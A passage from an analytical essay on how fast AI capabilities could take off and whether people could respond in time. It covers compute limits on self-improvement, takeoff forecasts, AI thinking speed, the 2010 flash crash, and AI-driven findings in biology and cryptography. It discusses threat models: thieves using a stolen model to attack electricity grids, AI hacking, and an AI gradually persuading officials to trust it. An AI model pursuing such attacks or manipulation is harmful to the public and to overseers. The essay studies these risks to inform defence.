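Even this could be too generous, because in the formula extra labour can make up for a shortage of computers without limit. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month. A million AI researchers could choose those experiments more carefully and learn more from each, but they could still run only 1,000 a month. If labour can't replace experiments beyond some point, adding more AI researchers past that point would achieve almost nothing.

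Evidence on how well labour can replace experiments is poor. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure this was inconclusive. The forecasting group AI Futures Project interviewed researchers for its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40%, which suggests that computing power is a mild bottleneck. But if labour grew 900-fold and computing power stayed the same, each unit of labour would have about a thousandth of the computing power it had before, and guesses about working with a tenth are a weak guide to the effect of such a large cut.

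Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if small experiments show what will happen at large scale. One analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that software for the main stage of training has improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements may therefore be useless without more chips. A more hopeful explanation is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they knew larger computers were coming.

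Training time also matters, because if progress speeds up while a training run still takes three months, new ideas will pile up until the next model is trained. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner. Forethought assumes that the length of a training run has to halve each time the pace of software progress doubles, and finds that this hardly changes its forecasts. Four such doublings would cut a 90-day run to less than six days. That seems possible, but runs can't keep getting shorter forever, and Ord's floor on generation time would apply once they stop.

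### Work that AI can't do

Automation also helps less if AI can improve only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, split evenly between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's share to zero, the total falls only to 50. Progress would look explosive at first, then stop once efficiency had doubled. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI will almost certainly be better at some parts of the work than others.

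According to Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks even 100% wouldn't bring a sudden change. He argues that AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but people will still do the hard-to-define work between tasks, and that work sets the pace. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they ship only moderately faster. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects a year or more of rapid progress but not a fast takeoff, because he thinks too much gets lost along the way.

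The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He observes that AI has solved problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, though there is little sign that it can ask profound new questions. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants a recipe that makes models better. Persistence and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas might be enough to find one. A researcher he knows believes that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

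The models' failure in Epoch's training-method test counts against this argument, because the task had a clear score to beat and Patel expects AI to do well on such problems. Developers have since released better models, though. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. His forecast depends on how soon models gain those abilities.

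The loop may also improve AI at AI research more than at other things. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that superintelligence across all fields would quickly follow once AI research is automated, because companies are concentrating on coding and on AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration limited to tasks with easily checked answers is more likely than a general one. Such a narrow acceleration would slow many of AI's effects on the economy, but I would not count on it to delay every kind of harm, since success at breaking into computers is also easy to check.

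Training data may slow progress further. Companies currently get much of their best data from people, through internet text, paid experts and exercises built from human-written software. Once AI is better than the experts, their data is no longer good enough, and AI has to produce its own. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that this would slow the loop without stopping it, because AI can produce better examples by thinking for longer, and training by trial and error already yields some data of superhuman quality.

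### How much room is left

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. To guess how far it could go, Forethought compares AI with the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations, by one estimate, while Forethought assumes the first AI able to automate AI research will need about 10^28 to train. Matching the brain would then make training 10,000 times more efficient. Training could become even more efficient than that, because the brain gets little data for its size, spends much of its time on things irrelevant to the job, and sends signals slowly.

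Adding these up, with wide margins, Forethought estimates a further improvement of between a million and ten million billion times, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. The upper figure is hard to take seriously as a measurement, and Forethought calls the uncertainty massive. The largest recorded gain in training efficiency it could find was about a hundredfold, over three years.

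The ceiling affects progress long before anyone reaches it. In Forethought's model, returns fall steadily with each doubling and hit zero at the ceiling. If they start at 1.2, they drop below one a sixth of the way there, after which progress slows. The period of acceleration is therefore fairly short on the model's central estimates. Ord adds that an explosion could stall well below the physical limits because of the chips, the type of algorithm, the data, or a flaw in the AI that started it.

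### Loops that run through hardware

All of this assumes that the number and quality of chips stay fixed, but AI could also improve the chips. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that would take half a year, and so on, so in theory computer speed would become infinite after four years. Ord says the obstacle is that new chips take time to make, especially when they need a new manufacturing method.

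Existing factories can make chips with better designs, so this loop requires manufacturing and installation but no construction. Making more chips is slower because it requires new factories, equipment and power supplies. A software loop needs none of this, so it could finish before the hardware loops contributed much.

The hardware loops still matter, because they relieve the shortage of chips for experiments. In one that is already running, better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. The world's total AI computing capacity already grows about 3.3-fold a year. But people can obstruct construction more easily than changes to code. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months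 of 2026. A takeoff that needed new factories would also be far more visible to outsiders than one inside a company's existing data centres.

### Forecasts of how long takeoff will take

Davidson's 2023 report gave one of the first detailed estimates. His median for going from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks was 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to *the ai explosion might never happen*, a LessWrong post. The model included growth in chips and spending as well as software. The report is now mostly of historical interest because it predates the evidence on how much AI helps with research.

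The 2025 Forethought paper starts later, when AI can already do all AI research, and holds computing power fixed. It estimates a 60% chance that software improvements then fit more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that they fit in more than ten. It puts the chance of three years of progress in four months at about 40%. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2, which could barely keep a story consistent, and the first version of ChatGPT. If AI made three years of progress in one, the 180-day response in the invented attack on electricity grids would span a year and a half of progress at the old rate. By the time the defenders finished their repairs, attackers could have much better models than the defenders had planned for.

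These percentages depend heavily on Forethought's guess about how much full automation would immediately speed up software progress. It assumes that software would improve between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Software supplied about half of past progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. On Forethought's assumptions, the chance that the initial jump alone is that big is about 60%, and the chance that it is big enough to fit ten years into one is about 17%. The jump by itself therefore nearly reproduces the headline forecasts, and the later acceleration and slowing roughly cancel out. The evidence for the jump includes a survey of just five researchers, whose estimates of the speedup in overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

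Larger groups have made more cautious forecasts. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. Just over a year later, METR judged that one company had probably doubled its pace. This is less than a tripling and is based on a different measure, but the superforecasters' figure now looks low.

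In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If both milestones fall in 2027, they will be less than a year apart. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

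The group relies mainly on METR's assessment, from which it calculates that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. It says reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. In September, Naam compared the scenario with measures of real-world research and found nothing resembling it. Both could be right, because AI that fails at research on its own can still speed up a company's work.

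Lifland and colleagues' fastest dates deserve some caution. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They kept the model and selected the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, which gives a median of February 2027 for the AI researchers. In those futures, AI was unusually good at research to begin with, so the selection partly builds in a fast takeoff. If the true speed-up is smaller, or the model is wrong in some other way, the date means little. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly leave out any further acceleration, range from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. These depend less on the model, though several still rely on Anthropic's own reports.

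Even a takeoff that isn't an intelligence explosion could be too fast for people to respond to. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that the argument over explosions is the right one to have. There is good reason to agree with him on the narrower question of speed, because once AI can do most AI research, even a constant fourfold speedup would bring two years of progress in the six months that a response might take.

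## What does an AI gain by thinking much faster than people?

People can also respond too late even if AI makes no further progress. An AI that is no cleverer than a person but thinks thirty times as fast could do a month's planning in a day. How much it gains from this speed depends on how much of the job is thinking.

A language model writes its reasoning and answers one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a word. Each token depends on the ones before it, so running extra copies of the model doesn't speed up a single chain of reasoning. A chain of 100,000 tokens takes 28 minutes at 60 tokens a second and just over two minutes at 750. Models that use tools also have to wait for a web page to load, a test to finish or a person to reply, and faster token generation doesn't shorten those waits.

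### How fast current models are

The leading models of autumn 2026 produce roughly 60 tokens a second at standard speed. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists 56 to 69 for the two models at various settings. The figures vary a little between comparisons. This one lists 66 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, while the company's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists 52.

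Developers also sell faster access to their models. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast for a higher price. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that a small group of customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed.

Ultrafast runs on unusual chips. For each new token, a chip has to go through all of the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), from the chips' maker, Cerebras, explains that ordinary AI chips lose time fetching the weights from separate memory. Each Cerebras chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and holds 44 gigabytes of memory, so the weights stay on the chip. Smaller models reached such speeds earlier than models near the frontier. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models,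 recalls showing a smaller model running at 2,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips in October 2024.

The table's comparisons with human speed assume that a token is three quarters of an English word and that a person reads 240 words a minute and types 40. They also assume that fast mode delivers its full 2.5-fold gain on a base of 60 tokens a second.

| Mode | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of reading speed | Multiple of typing speed |
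|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 | 2,700 | 11 | 68 |
| Fast mode | 150 | 6,750 | 28 | 170 |
| Ultrafast | 750 | 33,750 | 140 | 840 |

Reading speed is probably a better comparison for thinking than typing speed, since most people can think a sentence much faster than they can type it. By that measure, Fable 5.2's fast mode already runs at almost thirty times human speed. It costs $80 per million output tokens, so an hour of continuous output at 150 tokens a second would cost only about $43, plus the cost of input tokens.

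But words per minute is a poor measure of how quickly anyone gets work done. People do much of their thinking without words, and a model may write thousands of words to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at a glance. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* therefore lists time per task separately from output speed, since a fast model that writes at great length can finish after a slower one that writes less. Models also take time to begin answering. GPT-6 Astra takes 2.4 seconds at its lowest setting and 265 at its highest, presumably because it reasons at length first. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a feature that mainly raises output speed and is not aimed at this initial wait.

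### Speed and numbers

Developers can use a gain in efficiency to run an AI faster or to run more copies of it. Forethought gives an illustration from Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold increase in effective compute might lead to. It starts with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, and ends with 30 million much more capable ones at 120 times human speed. The number of AIs grows a thousandfold but their speed only fourfold. If we multiply the number of AIs by their speed and ignore the rise in ability, the total grows from the equivalent of 900,000 people to 3.6 billion.

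In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could give three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed, as well as better thinking. Six such increases would make the AIs 3.8 times as fast. He presents this as one possible way to divide the gains and calls the exercise speculative. A developer that cared more about speed could presumably run fewer, faster AIs.

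Greenblatt's version starts from 50 times human speed, but only a factor of 5 comes from thinking faster. Working around the clock without getting tired gives another 3, better coordination gives 2, and switching between cheaper and more expensive ways of running the model gives 2 more. These multiply to 60, which he rounds down. "50 times human speed" here therefore means doing 50 times as much work per calendar day, which shows how loosely people use the phrase.

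Greenblatt describes such a workforce as a million excellent researchers with the ability to combine 50 people into one who thinks 50 times faster. That ability matters when each step needs the result of the last. Suppose an intruder must get through a hundred computers in turn, because the password for each is hidden on the one before, and each computer takes an hour of thought at human speed. A hundred human-speed copies of an AI would still need a hundred hours, while one copy at 30 times human speed would need three hours and twenty minutes. If all the computers were open to attack from the start, the hundred copies would finish in an hour, before the fast one.

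### How slow steps limit a fast thinker

Most jobs include some steps that faster thinking can't shorten. If p is the share of the original time that goes on thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, then:

total speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, with 80 spent thinking and 20 waiting for equipment. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast would cut the thinking to 2.7 hours but would still wait 20, so the job would take 22.7 hours, about 4.4 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the job would still take 20 hours, so it could never be more than 5 times as fast.

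| Share of the job that is thinking | Speedup at 30 times human speed | Speedup at 120 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 | 55 | 100 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Unless nearly all of a job is thinking, going from 30 to 120 times human speed makes little difference.

Ultrafast mode shows the same effect. Cerebras tested it on GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks such as preparing reports, and found that whole tasks were finished 5.6 times as fast. If token generation was 14 times as fast in that test, then it took up about 88% of the original time, and speeding it up further could never make these tasks more than about 8.7 times as fast as they were originally. Cerebras sells the chips, so it had an incentive to report a high number.

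The formula assumes that the steps stay the same, but a fast thinker would change them. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, it sees them fitting several rounds into a working day. An AI could also run slow steps side by side, or think for longer about which ones it needs. In the 100-hour job, the 20 hours of waiting might be ten two-hour tests. Running them all at once would cut the wait to two hours and raise the ceiling from 5 to 50, but if each test depends on the previous result, the ceiling stays at 5.

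### Which kinds of harm would speed up most

Faster thinking would speed up almost every part of breaking into computers. An intruder spends most of the time reading code, choosing what to try and working out why it failed, while the target machines usually respond within seconds. Some waits are harder to shorten, such as when an attack needs an employee to open an email or when the intruder moves slowly to avoid setting off alarms. But hacking is generally near the top of the table, and attackers have already begun to use AI agents for it.

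Financial trading involves even less waiting, since an exchange matches orders in a fraction of a second. Persuasion is slower. A person still needs time to read a message and may take weeks to change their mind, so a faster AI doesn't persuade any one person much sooner. But an AI system that writes quickly and runs in many copies could hold a million separate conversations in an afternoon, which no political campaign has enough staff to do.

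Building, growing and shipping things usually takes a long time, however quickly someone plans the work. Concrete has to set, cells have to divide, and a cargo ship takes two or three weeks to cross the Pacific. Fast thinking is therefore much less help to anyone who needs a new factory, a biological culture or a large stock of weapons, although laboratory work can be sped up in other ways. These delays give some protection against physical attacks. But an AI or a criminal with a choice of methods would tend to avoid the slow ones, so the protection is weakest where someone can do great damage through computers alone.

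### What speed does to the time to respond

An AI that thinks at 30 times human speed gets two and a half years of thinking time while a government deliberates for a month, and ten days during an eight-hour night. If the 30 refers only to thinking speed, the difference is larger, because people stop working for evenings and weekends. A month has about 720 hours, so the AI would get 21,600 hours of thought, equal to almost eleven years of full-time work for a person.

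Those years would be less useful than they sound. Someone locked in a library for two and a half years could write very detailed plans but couldn't find out whether they worked. The AI would similarly have to wait to see how people and machines reacted to what it did.

In the invented attack on electricity grids, thieves stole a model on day 60 and needed 300 days to map the grids and plant their code. Testing produced a warning on day 10, and the response took 180 days, ending on day 190. If 80% of the thieves' 300 days was thinking and their AI does that part at 30 times human speed, the preparation takes 68 days, the point of no return moves to day 128, and the response finishes 62 days too late. If only half of the preparation was thinking, it takes 155 days, the point of no return is day 215, and the response finishes with 25 days to spare. Raising the AI's speed to 120 times human speed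 in the first case makes the point of no return only six days earlier. Defenders would therefore benefit more from knowing how much of an attack consists of waiting than from knowing exactly how fast the attacker's AI thinks.

Defenders can use fast AI too. OpenAI's engineers already use Ultrafast to read logs and help prepare a fix when one of the company's systems fails, though people still judge the result and decide whether to deploy it. In the example, grid operators and governments took 60 of the 180 days to agree. If AI made the other 120 days of work 4.4 times as fast, the whole response would take 87 days, and people would spend more than two thirds of that time reaching agreement.

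Developers could instead slow the AI down. Greenblatt suggests delaying some of what AIs do inside a company so that people have time to react, but he says the AIs would then have to do much less work in total. He thinks that unless someone actively slowed progress, people would have no hope of keeping up in a field where each result builds on a long series of earlier ones.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

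Financial markets have the longest history of harm that happens faster than people can react. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered in about half an hour. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that the Dow Jones index was already down about 1.5% by 2 p.m. amid worries about Greece's finances. SEC staff and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) then investigated together.

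According to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company left the selling to a program that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however quickly that meant selling.

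At first, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. But these firms avoid holding much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they and similar traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the fund wanted to sell. So they began passing the contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This made the market look busy, which led a program that sold a fixed share of the volume to sell more.

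By 2:45:28 the standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of what they had been that morning. At that moment, the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for a while, and between 2:40 and 3:00 over 20,000 trades filled people's orders at prices at least 60% away from where they had been. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

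None of the programs was intelligent by today's standards. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it, so their programs didn't need to malfunction for the crash to happen. Some of the causes are still disputed. According to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, in 2015 with fraud and market manipulation over thousands of orders he had planned to cancel. The timing is much less uncertain. Trading in the E-mini paused 13 minutes after the sale began. Investigators took almost five months to publish their findings, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates to 30 September, and prosecutors took almost five years to bring charges.

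### Why automatic halts worked, and where they wouldn't

People had set up the five-second pause long before they needed it. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's system stops all trades if such a chain would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. During the pause, traders can still place, change or cancel orders, and trading then restarts with an auction like the one that opens each day.

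The five-second pause was too short for a person to think through a crash, but long enough for traders' programs to place new orders and for buyers to return. According to the official report, a pause gives traders time to reassess and programs time to reset. The response took almost no time because no official had to notice the danger or approve the decision.

It helped that all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which could stop all of it. The E-mini pause did not directly stop trading in ordinary shares, which are bought and sold in many places. The rules that regulators added after 2010 also had gaps. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares, no longer matched the value of what the funds held.

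A halt also works only if things stop getting worse during it. In a market they do, because prices can't fall while nobody can trade. The exchanges also reversed much of the damage later by cancelling many of the most extreme trades. Payments between banks have some of the same features. So do AI agents running in their developer's own data centre, because the developer could pause them automatically if they did something unusual.

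An exchange can cancel a trade because the trade is an entry in its records, but nobody can undo the theft of a file once the thief has a copy. Shutting down an electricity grid to stop an attack would cause the blackout the attacker wanted. An infection keeps spreading while officials decide what to do. Even for harms that people could pause, someone has to decide in advance what will trigger the halt. A six-point move in an index is easy to measure, but no similar number tracks whether an AI is gradually persuading officials to trust it.

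## How much sooner would faster science bring dangerous technologies?

People can prepare an automatic halt only for a danger they already know about. AI that does scientific research could produce new dangers, perhaps faster than people could prepare for them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, unless developers collectively agree to slow down.

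### A century in a decade

Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. When they wrote, in early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends let developers run about 25 times as many equally able AIs each year as the year before.

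At first, 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort barely affects total research effort. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much research as people do. A year later it contributes 25% as much, and a year after that more than six times as much. From then on, total research effort grows at AI's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI's research effort will probably match that of human researchers within two decades, and possibly well within one.

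MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that for a century of progress to happen in a decade, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over that decade, nearly doubling every year. Like the growth model of AI research, their calculation accounts for crowding and for ideas getting harder to find. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped getting bigger and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Even then, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI catches up with people.

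To allow for experiments that thinking can't replace, they then cautiously raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a factor of a thousand to spare. This allowance is the weakest part of the argument, because they picked the number without deriving it. Where each experiment depends on the last, even unlimited extra thought may not be enough.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that average progress across fields can reach a century's worth even if some fields hardly move. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly while particle physics and drug development lagged. Researchers with almost unlimited time to think could also design much better experiments and learn more from old data. These points make the average more believable but less useful for judging danger, which depends on which fields speed up.

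To show what the pace would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. About 200 days then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, the same history would just take less time. But they wouldn't, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the decade to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

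### Amodei's estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar prediction for biology and medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*: AI would compress what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, notes that Amodei imagines this would make nearly all infectious and inherited diseases treatable and end most cancers.

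Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, such as new ways to read or edit genes, drive most progress in biology. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. This suggests that skill matters more than luck. If so, many AI systems skilled at research should make such discoveries more often.

He also lists limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals take time to grow, which slows experiments on them. Useful data may not exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and people's reluctance to change can hold back a technology that works, and physics makes some things impossible. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, but he is very sceptical that it could deliver a century of progress in a year.

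A critic on LessWrong objects that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is fair about any one of them, but a single slow step that AI can't avoid is enough to limit the overall speed, as the arithmetic of partial speedups shows. Amodei could therefore be wrong about most of his list and still be right about the limit. Medicine may even be slower than he expects, since MacAskill and Moorhouse put drug development among the fields that would speed up least.

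### What AI achieved in science in 2026

Mathematics needs little except thought, and AI has made great progress in it. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

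In October, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard a certain logic problem is. Anthropic says no human gave the model any input. An OpenAI model independently refuted the same hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Such results spread so fast in large part because people can check them quickly. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can confirm a complete attack on a code by running it to see whether it recovers the keys. A claim that an attack is somewhat faster than before is harder to check. A computer can verify the proof, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

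Biological research also requires laboratory tests. On 24 November OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. If every design had the same independent chance of success, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. A laboratory can therefore tolerate a failure rate of almost nine in ten when tests are cheap. But some targets are harder than others, and finding a protein that binds is only an early step in developing a medicine.

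Materials science is similar, since AI can propose a new alloy in moments, but somebody has to make it and test how it wears.

Experiments take longest when they involve patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on 9 September. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest stage before approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

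These delays are only partly reassuring about dangerous technologies. Drug trials take years and delay a medicine more than any other step, because regulators want proof that it is safe and that it works. Someone developing a weapon to hurt people doesn't need that proof, so this step may hardly delay them.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a bank agree on a secret key while others listen, and lets a phone check that a software update came from its maker. It relies on mathematical problems that seem to require more computation than any attacker could manage, but nobody has proved that they do. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) warned that, without such a proof, AI might break public-key cryptography by doing new mathematics.

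Earlier signs came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither finding affected a system in use.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, "in recent months, while testing unreleased models". The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to them. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

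Private discussions had begun much earlier. According to an Axios article that interstice (2026) copied to LessWrong in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the government since the summer. The companies hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and Axios couldn't establish whether all of them did.

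US agencies publicly disclosed the discovery on 2 December, and the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch to newer standards. The next day, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quoted a British official who had learned of the discovery through classified channels and confirmed that it was new and valid.

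Outsiders can't yet judge how bad the weaknesses are. Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings break any algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda concluded from NSA guidance that some widely used elliptic-curve algorithms are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst thinks the NSA would have recommended the same algorithms without any new attack.

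### Why the switch takes years

The world was lucky that replacements already existed. Governments had worried for years that quantum computers, which don't yet exist at the necessary scale, would break today's public-key cryptography. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST released three "post-quantum" standards, according to its *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. These standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the new weaknesses. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that people had waited more than eight years for them.

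Barker, Polk and Souppaya (2021) wrote in *Getting Ready for Post-Quantum Cryptography* that, even in the best case, full implementation of a cryptographic standard takes 5 to 15 years or more after publication. Organisations usually can't replace an algorithm until every part of a system can handle the new one. Some parts, such as equipment in electricity grids, stay in place for a decade or longer, and many organisations don't have a list of where they use public-key cryptography.

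Hurst gives an example of how slow this can be. The US government told its agencies to adopt DNSSEC, a system of signatures that protects the internet's address book, by December 2009. Almost seventeen years later, some federal websites still don't use it.

In June, before the public warning, an executive order set the US government's deadlines for post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The table compares these deadlines with the other dates.

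| Step | Time or deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the replacement standards | Over eight years, to August 2024 | Breaking Defense |
| Finding the new weaknesses | "Recent months" | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and OpenAI switch their own systems | First half of 2027 | Anthropic |
| Highest-priority UK systems switch | End of 2030 | Martin |
| Most important US federal systems switch | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | Matishak and Martin |
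| All US federal agencies finish | 2035 | Matishak and Martin |

Some of the switch to post-quantum encryption is further along than the deadlines suggest. About 70% of UK internet traffic already has this protection, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. The two AI companies moved their own switch forward from several years away to months away. Old equipment and neglected systems are much slower to change. Otto (2026) quotes a security executive in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* who expects the most trouble at critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff.

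For some secrets, the point of no return comes long before anyone can use an attack. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted messages to decrypt later. Upgrading next year won't protect a message that somebody recorded today. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the condition for trouble as a simple inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long the switch takes, and z is how long until someone has a working attack. A hospital that needs four years to switch and must protect records for ten is safe only if no attack arrives within fourteen years. If AI brings the attack forward from twenty years away to eight, records sent during the hospital's last six years under the old system will be exposed before their ten years are up. The hospital has already sent two years' worth of those records.

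On 30 November Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers who had seen the work two weeks earlier, found the attack far from practical. It needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are also impractical. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in the standards. But CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and recommends building systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one scheme. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's cyber security agency, gives similar advice because cryptography is developing faster than people are used to.

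Nobody has reported any harm from either discovery. The people who found the weaknesses wanted to fix them, and could keep the details secret while others prepared. But operators who don't know which algorithm is weak can't tell which systems to fix first, and the secrecy lasts only until someone else repeats the work. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is a good argument against a long pause in one country, but a weaker one against a short delay in publishing if defenders use the time to replace the weak algorithms.

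### Bostrom's vulnerable world

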